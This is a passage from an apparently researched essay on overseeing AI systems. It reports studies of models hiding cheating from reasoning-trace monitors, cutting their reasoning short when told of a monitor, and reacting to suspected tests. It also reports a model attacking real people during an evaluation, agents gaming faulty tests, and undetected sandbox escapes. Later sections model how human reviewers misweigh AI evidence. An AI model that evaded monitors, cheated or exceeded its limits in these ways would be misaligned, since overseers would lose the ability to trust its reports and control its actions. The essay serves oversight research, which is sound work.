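| Heavy (k = 10), monitor only reads | 5.7% | 89.6% | 4.7% |
| Heavy, monitor penalises | 54.8% | 0.0% | 45.2% |

After light training, the penalty looks successful, with total cheating at about 5% with it and 45% without it. After heavy training, it still halves cheating, but the traces reveal almost none of what remains. An overseer who only reads the traces and blocks any cheating they reveal would miss cheating on 4.7% of tasks, compared with 45.2% for an overseer who also uses the penalty. Reading without penalising also gives the overseer an obvious reason to repair the reward, whereas an overseer who penalises sees clean traces and may think the problem is solved.

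The numbers are invented, but Baker, Huizinga and colleagues found the same pattern in an OpenAI experiment, reported in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). They trained a reasoning model on coding tasks and used a second model to monitor its traces for signs of cheating. When they added the monitor's verdict to the reward, light training improved the model's behaviour. With heavier training, the model learned to keep cheating without showing its intention in the trace.

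This experiment is therefore evidence against penalising reasoning traces, not against reading them. But developers can also penalise traces by accident. OpenAI found that it had done so while training some of the models it released, and after investigating, it concluded that the effect on monitorability was probably small. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* estimated that this evidence removed 80% of the extra concern that the news would otherwise have caused. A limited amount of accidental penalising may therefore do little damage, as the light-training rows of the table suggest.

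Traces can also become less informative even when nobody scores them. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) attributes some of this loss to rewards that favour the wrong behaviour. It also notes that because the same model writes both the trace and the answer, training that changes one may change the other, which is hard to avoid.

Training can also make reasoning traces easier to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes rewarding a model for traces that do more to reduce uncertainty about its output. The method uses no monitor, so the model has no monitor's verdict to avoid. Bakker and Anwar tried it on three models whose traces other researchers' methods had made harder to monitor, including one trained against a monitor, and monitorability improved in all three. But a trace can predict an output without revealing the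 motive behind it, so the method may help less when the overseer needs to know the motive.

### Telling a model about the monitor

Early in 2026, models seemed to have little ability to control what appeared in their reasoning traces. They also seemed to have no reason to evade monitors, which made evasion hard to study directly. *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought* instead measured whether models could follow instructions about what to leave out of a trace. The scores were low, which OpenAI called good news in its summary of the work. Larger models had somewhat more control, but longer reasoning and more training after the initial stage reduced it.

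GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, obeyed such instructions far more often than two earlier OpenAI models. For traces of about 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), it obeyed them 60.9% of the time, according to passages of its system card quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*. The rates for the earlier models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 Thinking, were 16.1% and 1.7%. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning can increase this control, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding. The effect of reinforcement learning may depend on the model and the kind of training.

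A model that can control its reasoning when asked may not do so unprompted. This ability also doesn't reliably predict how much a monitor will miss. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared 12 models and found that the relationship between control and monitorability depended on the instruction the models had to follow and the monitoring test the researchers used.

OpenAI's own testing of Astra provides more direct evidence. In one evaluation, telling the model that its reasoning was monitored could make it shorten its traces disproportionately, according to a passage of the system card quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. Greater capability can't be the whole explanation, because the model shortened its traces in response to being told about the monitor. *Astra is hard to monitor* adds that the shortening was greatest when the model was doing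 something it shouldn't, and treats this as a sign that the model knew it was misbehaving. That is possible, but a model could also have learned from its training text that people write less in such situations.

The practical effect was smaller than it might seem. In a comment quoted in the same article, OpenAI researcher Tomek Korbak says monitors that could see both reasoning and actions still worked reliably. He adds that OpenAI found no evidence of successful evasion on tasks that Astra couldn't do without written reasoning. Many of the card's most worrying results come from tests in which the researchers told the model to avoid detection.

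### Models that suspect a test

A model can suspect that it is being observed without being told. The Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026) describes findings that UK AISI published in December 2026. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its trace that the evaluators were reading its reasoning.

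In Anthropic's own audit, investigators examined the model's internal activity as well as its text, and a judge scored whether awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice, rather than just whether the model had considered the possibility. The judge found that it had in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic reported almost nothing about the direction or size of the changes in these choices.

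That gap makes the audit's other results hard to interpret. Suppose such an audit finds violations in 5% of transcripts. If none of these were among the 43% of transcripts where awareness shaped the choice, and all of that 43% would otherwise have been violations, the rate without awareness would be 48%. If awareness caused all the recorded violations and prevented none, the rate without it would be 0%. Both extremes are unlikely, but the 43% figure alone can't rule them out.

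An incident at UK AISI in July 2026 suggests that evaluators can't safely assume models behave better when they suspect a test, making test results too favourable. During an evaluation of its hacking skills, Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets weren't real. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Its stated belief in a simulation may therefore have been an excuse. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

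### An auditor in the team chat

Few studies randomly vary whether AI agents think a person is watching. Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, did so with 420 teams across seven models. Each team had three agents running the same model (1,260 in all) and a fourth member that the researchers controlled. Each agent had to write a short program that passed five automatic tests, but one test contradicted the written instructions, so an agent could pass all five only by cheating. The researchers also told the agents not to discuss their tasks with one another.

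Half the teams received one extra sentence saying that a human auditor reviewed the team chat. Ozer and colleagues expected the agents on these teams to be less likely to break the rule against discussing their tasks. Instead, 6.3% of them posted about their own task, compared with 3.2% of agents on the other teams.

Only 60 of the 1,260 agents posted anything, so the doubling is an increase from about 20 agents in teams without an auditor to about 40 in teams with one. DeepSeek V4 Pro accounted for most of the agents that posted but little of the increase, with 19 posting in teams without an auditor and 24 in teams with one. For the other six models combined, the published percentages imply an increase from 1 agent to 16.

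Most posts pointed out the faulty test, and several addressed the team lead. Ozer and colleagues suggest that the agents treated the auditor as an audience, not a threat. If so, the announcement led the agents to break a rule more often but also gave the overseer more information about the problem. Anyone who measured only obedience would count this as a failure, even though the posts would help an auditor looking for faulty tests.

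Cheating was somewhat less common in the teams with an auditor. This was true whether the fourth team member admitted to cheating (62.4% with an auditor, 70.0% without), described an honest solution (52.4% and 59.0%) or said nothing (61.4% and 64.3%). Ozer and colleagues call this comparison exploratory, and the extra sentence was about the chat, not the code. In an earlier study, Ozer and Nti told agents that an auditor would review their changes to files, which had only weak effects on cheating.

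The model affected cheating far more than the auditor did. Two Claude models never cheated, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash cheated every time the fourth member was silent. A warning about an auditor can reduce cheating only in models that cheat sometimes but not always. The experiment also provides no evidence about hidden reasoning, because the auditor supposedly read the chat, not the reasoning traces.

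### Reasoning that a model no longer writes down

Much of the recent loss of monitorability may come from models needing to write down less of their reasoning, rather than from a reaction to being watched. A person who gets better at mental arithmetic also writes fewer steps, without trying to hide anything. UK AISI tested how well AI models could solve mathematics problems without writing any working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that the institute estimated would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. *Astra is hard to monitor* reports a warning from UK AISI that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, which could exaggerate the improvement.

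OpenAI's November study found that this ability improves as the underlying model gets better at predicting text, and that some architectural changes also increase it. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for the link with prediction. Developers improve prediction to make models more capable, so they are likely to lose some visible reasoning even if they never penalise a trace or mention a monitor.

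Suppose a monitor catches 95% of harmful actions when the model has to plan them in writing, and 60% when only the actions are visible. If 80% of harmful actions require written planning, the monitor catches 88% overall. If a more capable model needs written planning for only 40%, the monitor catches 74%, even though the model has not reacted to being monitored. With the losses from the approve-or-block example and a false alarm rate of 10%, the overseer's expected loss rises from 0.32 to 0.60 per action.

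The overseer is still better off with this monitor than without one, since blocking everything gives a loss of 0.80. The danger is that an overseer keeps trusting a clean trace as much as before.

OpenAI attributes Astra's decline in monitorability to greater capability, and denies that architectural changes or pressure on its reasoning traces caused it. *Astra is hard to monitor* disputes this, arguing that the decline was larger than past trends would predict. It also points out that monitorability fell most in tests where the trace could count against the model, which is hard to explain by capability alone. But greater capability and a reaction to being monitored are compatible explanations, because a model that doesn't need written reasoning can write less of it when told about a monitor and still do the task.

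Monitoring only actions doesn't fully solve the problem. The trade outlet Forkast reports that monitors of this kind did better on Astra than on its predecessor, but UK AISI found the opposite trend when it asked models to break out of simulated sandboxes, which are environments that restrict what an agent can reach. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without triggering an alert, compared with under 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. The institute tested a version of the model without its usual safeguards. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

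These findings come from *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a technical report by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026). The researchers conclude that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

### How far the reputation models carry over

Prat's technician repairs the wrong part because doing so looks more competent. For a model in training, the reward plays the role of reputation. The analogy is close if the reward depends on how the trace looks. Honest and dishonest behaviour then come to produce the same trace, so reading it no longer helps to tell them apart. The mechanism may even be more dependable in models than in people, since the model doesn't need to understand what the monitor wants.

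Prat also found that experts conform less when the principal can see the consequences of their actions. The equivalent for AI would be to base rewards on results that the model can't easily fake and leave its reasoning traces out of the score. This looks sensible but incomplete, because a monitor also has to measure results, and heavy training against an imperfect measure can teach a model to exploit its gaps, as the raters in the 2024 experiments found.

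The analogy is much weaker once training ends. A deployed model usually gains nothing from a particular observer's good opinion, so its reaction depends on habits it acquired earlier. Reputation theory doesn't predict those habits. Astra wrote less when told about a monitor, while the agents in the auditor experiment wrote more. An overseer therefore has to measure each model's reaction by running the same tasks with and without announcing the monitor.

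The reputation models also don't account for the fact that an AI model may need its written reasoning to complete a task. Prat's technician can choose a repair for appearances and lose nothing, but an AI model that leaves out reasoning it needs will fail at the task. UK AISI found that even recent models struggled to keep specified content out of traces tens of thousands of words long, and it still considers monitoring useful when misbehaviour requires long reasoning or is hard to conceal. For now, this limits how much a model can hide on the hardest tasks, but the limit weakens as models learn to do more without writing out their reasoning.

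## Why can a reviewer judge worse with more evidence?

People don't reliably follow Bayes' rule, and some of their mistakes make extra evidence harmful even when all of it is genuine. An overseer who follows the rule and decides alone does no worse, on average, with more evidence, as long as the AI system behaves the same whether or not anyone watches it and its logs stay as reliable as they were when the overseer learned to read them.

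### Counting one log twice

Suppose a reviewer must decide whether an agent did each of its tasks correctly. The agent got half of them wrong, and accepting a wrong result is as bad as rejecting a correct one. The reviewer has an automatic summary of the agent's log, whose verdict is right 70% of the time, and an independent test, which is right 80% of the time.

Evidence like this is easiest to combine as log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, because the log-odds of independent pieces of evidence add up. The summary contributes ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85 and the test contributes ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39. When they conflict, which happens in 38% of cases, the reviewer should follow the test. A reviewer who does so is right in 80% of all cases.

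Now the developer adds an AI-written explanation of what the agent did. The AI works from the same log and always reaches the same verdict as the summary, so the explanation contains no new evidence. But the reviewer treats it as a second opinion:

summary and explanation: 0.85 + 0.85 = 1.70

test: 1.39

The reviewer now sides with the summary in every conflict. Accuracy falls from 80% to 70%, and the false acceptance rate rises from 20% to 30%. This mistake is called correlation neglect, or treating two pieces of evidence as independent when they share a source. It also makes the reviewer overconfident. In a conflict, the reviewer thinks the summary has a 58% chance of being right, when the true figure is 37%. When everything agrees, the reviewer is 96% sure of a verdict that is right 90% of the time.

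An explanation can do harm even if it adds some real information. Suppose the AI rereads the log, catches some of the summary's errors, and never disputes a correct summary. The reviewer knows how accurate each source is but treats them all as independent.

| Share of the summary's errors that the explanation catches | Accuracy of an ideal reviewer | Accuracy of a reviewer who double-counts |
|---|---|---|
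| No explanation | 80% | 80% |
| 0% | 80% | 70% |
| 20% | 81.2% | 74.8% |
| 50% | 85% | 82% |

An ideal reviewer benefits if the explanation catches any errors, because a disputed summary is certain to be wrong. A reviewer who double-counts benefits only if the explanation catches more than five twelfths of the errors, or about 42%. Below that threshold, counting the old information twice does more harm than the new information does good.

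Treating correlated sources as independent can lead people far astray because agreement between independent sources is such strong evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the people who have it and 1% of those who don't. After a single flag, the chance of disease is only 6.5%. If both flag the same patient and their errors are independent, the chance rises to 83.1%. If the AI had copied the doctor's flag, the chance would still be 6.5%, but a doctor who mistook the copy for independent confirmation would believe it was 83.1%.

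### Which ways of updating are safe

People can misjudge evidence in many ways besides double-counting it. Whitmeyer asks which ways of updating keep Blackwell's guarantee, and mainly considers what he calls systematic distortions, in which a person's belief depends only on what the correct belief would be. Whenever Bayes' rule gives a probability μ, the person believes φ(μ), whatever the evidence was. Examples include always moving half as far as the evidence warrants and always exaggerating by a fixed formula.

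The theorem has two requirements. A more informative signal must not lower the person's expected payoff in any decision, and every such improvement must raise it in at least one. The person chooses using their own beliefs, but Whitmeyer calculates the expected payoffs using the correct ones. He proves that only one systematic distortion meets both requirements, φ(μ) = μ, which is Bayes' rule.

His illustration can easily be restated as a request to approve an action. Approving the action gains 20 if it is safe and loses 30 if it is harmful, while blocking it gives 0. The action is initially equally likely to be safe or harmful, and approving it is worthwhile only if the probability that it is safe is above 60%.

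Suppose a signal either proves an action harmful or raises the probability that it is safe to 56.25%. The overseer should block the action in both cases, for a payoff of 0. But an overseer who overreacts to the favourable result and puts the probability at 62.5% will approve the action, losing 1.9 on average each time. Without the signal, they would have blocked it and lost nothing.

An overseer who underreacts has a different problem. Suppose their estimate moves only half as far from 50% as it should. The table compares a weaker signal with a stronger one that splits the weaker signal's favourable reading in two.

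| Signal | Correct probability of safety | Overseer's belief | Decision | How often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 0% | 25% | Block | 1/3 |
| Weaker | 75% | 62.5% | Approve | 2/3 |
| Stronger | 0% | 25% | Block | 1/3 |
| Stronger | 62.5% | 56.25% | Block | 1/3 |
| Stronger | 87.5% | 68.75% | Approve | 1/3 |

The weaker signal gives an expected payoff of 5, but the stronger one gives only 4.6 because the overseer now blocks some actions worth approving. Both are better than the 0 the overseer would get with no signal. In general, a person who underreacts may do worse with more information than with less, but never worse than with none. Whitmeyer credits this result to Morris and Shin (1997) and Braghieri (2023).

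Overreacting to evidence can be far worse than underreacting to it. In *The Perils of Overreaction*, von Beringe and Whitmeyer (2024) imagine an adversary who knows how a person misreads evidence and offers them a set of choices, which they can decline. The adversary can make the person's expected loss as large as it likes if they overreact, but can't make them lose anything on average if they underreact. Von Beringe and Whitmeyer suggest that this may be why people underreact so often in simple experiments. An AI agent that chose its approval requests to exploit an overseer would be in a similar position if it knew how that overseer misreads evidence.

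The proof of Whitmeyer's theorem uses a graph of the person's true expected payoff against the correct belief. More information spreads the correct beliefs out around the same average, so it is harmless in every decision only if this graph never bulges upwards. A graph of that shape can jump only at its ends.

Now suppose the person believes y when the correct belief is x. We can invent a decision in which approving and blocking look equally good at y, although approving is clearly worse at x. If slightly different evidence could push the person's belief to either side of y, they would switch from one action to the other, and the true payoff would jump. To avoid this, every correct belief close to x has to produce exactly the same mistaken belief y. But then the person can't make use of evidence that distinguishes between those correct beliefs, so some improvements in the signal never help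 in any decision. That breaks the second requirement, so there can't be any belief that the person gets wrong. (A separate step deals with complete certainty.)

The second requirement matters because, when there are only two possibilities, such as safe and harmful, one kind of error satisfies the first. An overseer who updates correctly but keeps their estimate between 10% and 90% never loses from more information, though they waste any evidence that would justify greater certainty. Whitmeyer also looks at rules that depend on the signal as a whole. Among these, Bayes' rule is the only one that qualifies under some further conditions, but without them other rules qualify too.

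Double-counting falls outside the main class. In the log example, the explanation changes the reviewer's belief but not the correct belief, so no fixed φ can map one to the other. The worked example, not the theorem, shows that double-counting can do harm.

Reviewers may not notice when more evidence makes their judgment worse. Whitmeyer points out that if we calculate payoffs using a person's own beliefs, having some information always looks at least as good as having none. A reviewer may therefore sincerely report that a new panel helps even if it doesn't.

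### Radiologists with an AI's predictions

The most detailed evidence on how professionals combine an AI's output with their own judgement comes from a radiology experiment. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients. Along with each X-ray, the radiologists saw the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the AI used.

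For each condition, the radiologists gave a probability that the patient had it and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. Most read different patients in each of the four situations. Others read the same patients with and without the AI, either weeks apart or one after the other, so the researchers could see how each radiologist's judgment of a patient changed. The main analysis covers two broad conditions: airspace opacity, and abnormalities of the heart and central chest.

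The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and an ideal combination of its predictions with a radiologist's own reading would have been more accurate than 86% of them. Seeing the AI's predictions moved the radiologists' probability estimates 18% closer to the AI's. But on average their accuracy didn't improve, and they took about 4% longer.

Clinical history reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%, whether or not they had the AI. More information was therefore not harmful in itself, and the radiologists made some use of a familiar kind of evidence.

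The AI's predictions made radiologists more accurate in some cases and less accurate in others, and these effects cancel out in the average. Confident predictions that a condition was absent improved accuracy, while uncertain predictions reduced it. The predictions also helped radiologists who had been unsure themselves, but harmed those who had been confident that the condition was absent. An ideal reviewer wouldn't lose accuracy in any of these cases.

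### Underweighting the AI and double-counting the X-ray

To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues fitted an equation for the radiologist's belief after seeing the AI's prediction:

final log-odds = b × (AI's evidence) + d × (radiologist's own log-odds)

The AI's evidence is a log-likelihood ratio, ln[P(prediction | ill) / P(prediction | healthy)]. Under Bayes' rule, the weights on the AI's evidence (b) and the radiologist's own evidence (d) both equal 1, and both probabilities are conditional on what the radiologist has already seen. A radiologist with b greater than d gives the AI too much weight relative to their own evidence, which is called automation bias. One with b less than d gives it too little, which is automation neglect. A radiologist can also miscalculate the AI's evidence by ignoring that they and the AI have looked at the same X-ray, which is a general form of correlation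 neglect.

In the best-fitting version of the equation, where b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, radiologists make both mistakes. They give the AI's prediction too little weight, and they treat it as independent of their own reading even though both are based on the same X-ray. The researchers' measure of misfit was 3 for this version and about 30 for the two versions in which radiologists account for the shared X-ray.

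Giving the AI too little weight can't explain the harm. Suppose a radiologist recommends follow-up whenever the probability of illness is above one third, and starts at 25%. If the AI's evidence should raise this to 50%, a radiologist who underweights it may stop at 30% or at 40%. Stopping at 30% leaves the decision unchanged, while stopping at 40% changes it to follow-up, as Bayes' rule would. So when an underweighted prediction changes a decision, the new decision is the right one given the evidence. This assumes that radiologists weight their own evidence correctly, and the estimate of 0.88 for d is fairly close to that. Overweighting can cause harm because it can push a belief across the threshold when the evidence doesn't justify it.

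Correlation neglect can even push a belief in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, a radiologist puts the chance for one patient at 20%, and the AI predicts 30%. On its own, the AI's prediction is evidence of illness, since it is well above 10%. But the radiologist has already seen the shadow on the X-ray that raised it. Suppose that when ill patients have such a shadow, the AI usually predicts much more than 30%. The prediction is then mildly reassuring, and the correct probability might be 15%. A radiologist with the estimated weights goes up to 30% instead:

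0.26 × 1.35 + 0.88 × (−1.39) ≈ −0.87, or 30%

If the radiologist had given both full weight, their estimate would have risen to 49%. Underweighting the AI made the error smaller in this example but didn't remove it. In the data, too, when the AI predicted between 20% and 60%, seeing its prediction raised the radiologists' probabilities on average, whereas Bayes' rule would have lowered them.

The researchers also sorted the radiologists' readings by how someone would respond to the AI if they ignored the fact that the radiologist and the AI saw the same X-ray, but otherwise updated correctly. Across all readings, the average error was about 0.22, where 0 is perfect.

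| Response of somebody who ignores the shared X-ray | Share of readings | Change in error when radiologists saw the AI's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too far | 25.1% | −0.095 |
| Right direction, too far | 52.4% | +0.032 |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 |

Together these changes come to only about +0.002, which is why the predictions seemed to make no difference on average. The fitted equation correctly predicts the direction of all three changes but underestimates their size, so the radiologists may have made other mistakes too.

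Underweighting does no harm here because Agarwal and colleagues compare having the AI with not having it, and someone who underreacts can't do worse with the AI than without it. Whitmeyer's proof that only Bayes' rule is safe also covers comparisons between more and less information. A hospital whose radiologists underweight the AI could therefore get worse results after replacing it with a more informative one, just as the overseer's payoff fell from 5 to 4.6 with the stronger signal. The results would still be no worse than without any AI.

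### How far to trust the radiology result

Accuracy in this experiment means agreement with a panel of five experienced chest radiologists, who had the X-ray and the clinical history. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, and doctors order the available tests only for some patients, so a panel is a reasonable substitute for the truth. But if the AI noticed something all five experts missed, it would be counted as an AI error. The pattern held when the researchers excluded ambiguous cases, lowered the threshold for calling a patient ill, or replaced the panel's opinions with those of the other participants. These checks make it unlikely that a few borderline cases produced the result, but they can't rule out errors that radiologists in general share.

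The AI was also an older system, CheXpert, from 2019. It was trained on about 224,000 X-rays and used only the image. A modern system might be confident more often, and the radiologists gained most from confident predictions. It might also use the clinical history, which would give the AI more information but leave the radiologist with less that the AI didn't already have.

Nobody knows yet whether training corrects the error. All participants received instructions and 50 example cases with the AI's output, and had to answer questions about the AI correctly before starting. About 60% had used AI tools in radiology before. Brief training and ordinary experience evidently weren't enough, but the experiment didn't test months of practice with feedback. According to Agarwal and colleagues, Yu and colleagues (2024) found that neither experience nor skill reliably predicted which radiologists gained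 from the AI, while Martin (2026) found that those who judged their own accuracy better gained more. Training people to judge their own reliability may therefore be more promising than giving them more practice with the tool, though this correlation doesn't prove it would work.

The averages also leave out differences between radiologists, 48% of whom improved with the AI. The researchers conclude that, unless training can correct the mistakes, most cases should go either to the AI or to a radiologist working without it. The section on informing overseers without these harms discusses this idea.

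### How much the reviewer and the AI have in common

The harm from double-counting depends on how much of the AI's information the reviewer already has. Amin and colleagues model this by imagining that a situation contains many small clues. The reviewer has some and the AI has some, and the overlap λ is the share of the AI's clues that the reviewer also has.

The reviewer estimates a number, such as the risk an agent poses, and wants the expected squared error to be small. Let τ₀ be the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, τ_H that of the reviewer's clues and τ_A that of the AI's, where precision again means one divided by the variance of the error. The errors are then:

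reviewer alone: 1 / (τ₀ + τ_H)

AI alone: 1 / (τ₀ + τ_A)

reviewer who double-counts, with the AI: 1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A

With no overlap, the last term vanishes and the reviewer is right to treat the AI as independent. With overlap, comparing the formulas shows that the AI helps this reviewer only if

τ_A > (2λ − 1)(τ₀ + τ_H)

Even a very weak AI helps if λ is below one half, because the right-hand side is then negative, but a weak AI does harm if λ is above one half. The threshold is one half because, when the AI is weak, counting an old clue twice hurts about as much as a new clue helps.

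For example, let τ₀ and τ_H both be 1, so that the reviewer's error without the AI is 0.500. A weak AI with a precision of 0.2 and an overlap of 60% reduces an ideal reviewer's error to 0.492, but a reviewer who double-counts ends up at 0.504. The AI's new information reduces the error by 0.008 when used correctly, and double-counting adds 0.013.

A stronger AI eventually helps even a reviewer who double-counts, but at some point it does better still without the reviewer. If the overlap is moderate, this happens once τ_A exceeds

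[τ_H − 2λτ₀ + √((τ_H − 2λτ₀)² + 8λτ_H(τ₀ + τ_H))] / 4λ

If λ is at least ½ + τ_H / (2(τ₀ + τ_H)), which is 75% in this example, the AI becomes more accurate than the reviewer before it is precise enough to improve the reviewer's judgment, so using the two together is never the best choice. The table shows which arrangement has the smallest error as the AI's precision rises, with τ₀ and τ_H still equal to 1.

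| Overlap λ | Reviewer alone is best | Reviewer with AI is best | AI alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Never | Below 2.56 | Above 2.56 |
| 60% | Below 0.40 | 0.40 to 1.21 | Above 1.21 |
| 90% | Below 1 | Never | Above 1 |

Amin and colleagues conclude that automation is unavoidable if AI keeps improving and people don't get better at using it. This follows in their model only because of the double-counting, since an ideal reviewer with even one clue that the AI lacks always adds something. The model also measures only the size of the error, so it leaves out other reasons for keeping a person in charge, such as catching an AI that has been tampered with.

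Amin and colleagues show that if an AI improves by collecting more clues from the same pool, the share of its clues that overlap with the reviewer's stays about the same. A tool that summarises logs the reviewer has already read will have a high overlap however well it writes, while a test that runs the agent's code on new inputs should have a lower one. Amin and colleagues list measuring λ as future work, and nobody seems to have done it for any oversight tool.

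The model assumes that the reviewer gives the AI's evidence full weight, which the radiologists didn't. If the reviewer gives it only a fraction b of that weight, the same calculation shows that a weak AI does harm only when

λ > 1 − b/2

At the radiologists' b of 0.26, this threshold is 87% instead of 50%. The numbers don't transfer directly, because the radiologists judged whether a condition was present rather than estimated a quantity. But the direction makes sense, and it also holds in the log example, where a reviewer who gave the explanation less than 64% of its apparent weight would have kept following the test and stayed at 80%.

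Automation neglect can therefore protect people from some of the effects of correlation neglect. An employer who persuades reviewers to trust the AI more, without teaching them what it has in common with their own evidence, could make their decisions worse. In the model, this happens with a weak AI at any overlap between 50% and 87%.

### Why a true fact can mislead

Reviewers can also go wrong by ignoring why they are seeing one fact and not another. Some tools highlight a few details of each case for the reviewer. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) compares sophisticated reviewers, who know how the tool chooses and learn from the choice, with naive ones, who take each highlighted fact at face value, like the overseers in the off-switch games who ignored why the AI had asked.

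In one of their examples, which we can apply to code review, an agent has changed two files. Both are fine, only the first is faulty, or only the second is, with equal probability. The tool can reveal the state of at most one file. The reviewer then estimates the probability that each file is faulty, and the loss is the sum of the squared errors.

Suppose both files are fine. With nothing highlighted, the reviewer gives each file a probability of 1/3, for a loss of 2/9, or about 0.22. If the tool reveals that the first file is fine, a naive reviewer correctly gives that file 0 but raises the probability for the second to 1/2, because only two cases are left. The loss rises to 0.25, so learning a true and relevant fact has made the reviewer less accurate overall.

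A single bad case is consistent with Blackwell. If the tool always revealed the state of the first file, the average loss across the three cases would fall from 0.44 to 0.17, even for a naive reviewer. But this tool has access to both files, and what it reveals can vary from case to case. Its best policy for a naive reviewer is to point out the faulty file when there is one and otherwise reveal nothing, which gives an average loss of 0.074. If it also highlights a sound file when both are fine, the average loss rises to 0.083. A sophisticated reviewer would have no loss under either policy, since they would infer that both files were sound when the tool pointed out no fault. A naive reviewer who could see the state of both files would also have no loss.

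But designing for sophisticated readers is risky. Guo and Spiess show that a tool can use its choice of facts as a code, so that a reader who knows the code can work out everything while a naive reader ends up far from the truth. They also prove that finding the best policy for sophisticated readers is NP-hard, even if the tool can highlight only one fact. For naive readers, the problem is manageable if the number of highlighted facts is small and fixed.

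They tried several policies on data about 1,521 homes in the Minneapolis area, using a simulated naive reader who had to estimate each home's price and other characteristics. The reader made smaller errors when shown up to ten facts, chosen separately for each home, than when shown all 43 facts other than the price. The algorithm had access to the right answers, so it could choose the facts that moved the reader towards them. Few oversight tools would have that advantage. A tool that summarises an agent's work usually has no information about whether the work is sound, so it can't choose facts in the same way.

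## Do explanations and reasoning traces help people catch AI errors?

In many experiments, explanations have simply made people agree with the AI more often. Designers of oversight tools often hope that an explanation will expose a wrong answer because the reasons behind it will look wrong too. Explanations seem to help people catch errors mostly when checking the explanation takes less effort than redoing the task.

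### People who could see a model's formula

Researchers studied this question with simple statistical models before chatbots became common. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some saw only the model's predicted price, while others also saw the formula behind it. An ideal reader could have ignored the formula, so by Blackwell's theorem seeing it should have done no harm.

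The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, however many bedrooms there were. This worked well for ordinary apartments but gave a very high price to an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who saw the formula had the information to spot this problem, but they stayed closer to the inflated price than people who saw only the prediction. Their estimates were also less accurate for a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms.

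Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 people in total, and the formula did harm in three of them. It did no harm in the other, where people estimated every price themselves before they saw the model. In the final experiment, it also did no harm among people who saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. The researchers suggest that the formula distracted people from the apartment itself. The results fit that explanation, although they did not measure attention directly.

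People who saw a short formula were better at predicting the model's output, but they were no better at deciding when to follow it.

### More agreement or better judgment?

An explanation can look helpful when all it does is persuade. Suppose a reviewer accepts or rejects each of an AI's answers, and a share q of the answers is right. If the reviewer accepts a share A of the right answers and a share F of the wrong ones, then

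accuracy = q × A + (1 − q) × (1 − F)

An explanation that raises both A and F by d changes accuracy by (2q − 1)d. If the AI is right 87% of the time, making the reviewer 10 percentage points more likely to accept any answer raises accuracy by 7.4 points, even though the reviewer is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If the AI is right half the time, the same increase has no effect on accuracy.

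This casts doubt on many early reports that explanations help. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) found that those studies generally used AIs much more accurate than the people they advised. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time.

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks and examples on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Their 1,626 participants either judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the US law school admission test. Some saw the AI's answer and confidence. Others also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words in the review.

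The AI's answers helped in all three tasks, but explanations added no measurable benefit. On beer reviews, people were right 89% of the time with the AI's answer and confidence alone, and 88% of the time with an explanation as well. As with the radiologists in the previous section, the average combined gains and losses. Explanations often made people more accurate when the AI was right. When it was wrong, explanations made people less accurate on the beer reviews and logic questions, but more accurate on the book reviews. Most people could judge the book reviews correctly on their own, so they may have learned to distrust the AI after seeing obvious mistakes.

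### Reasoning traces and two-sided explanations

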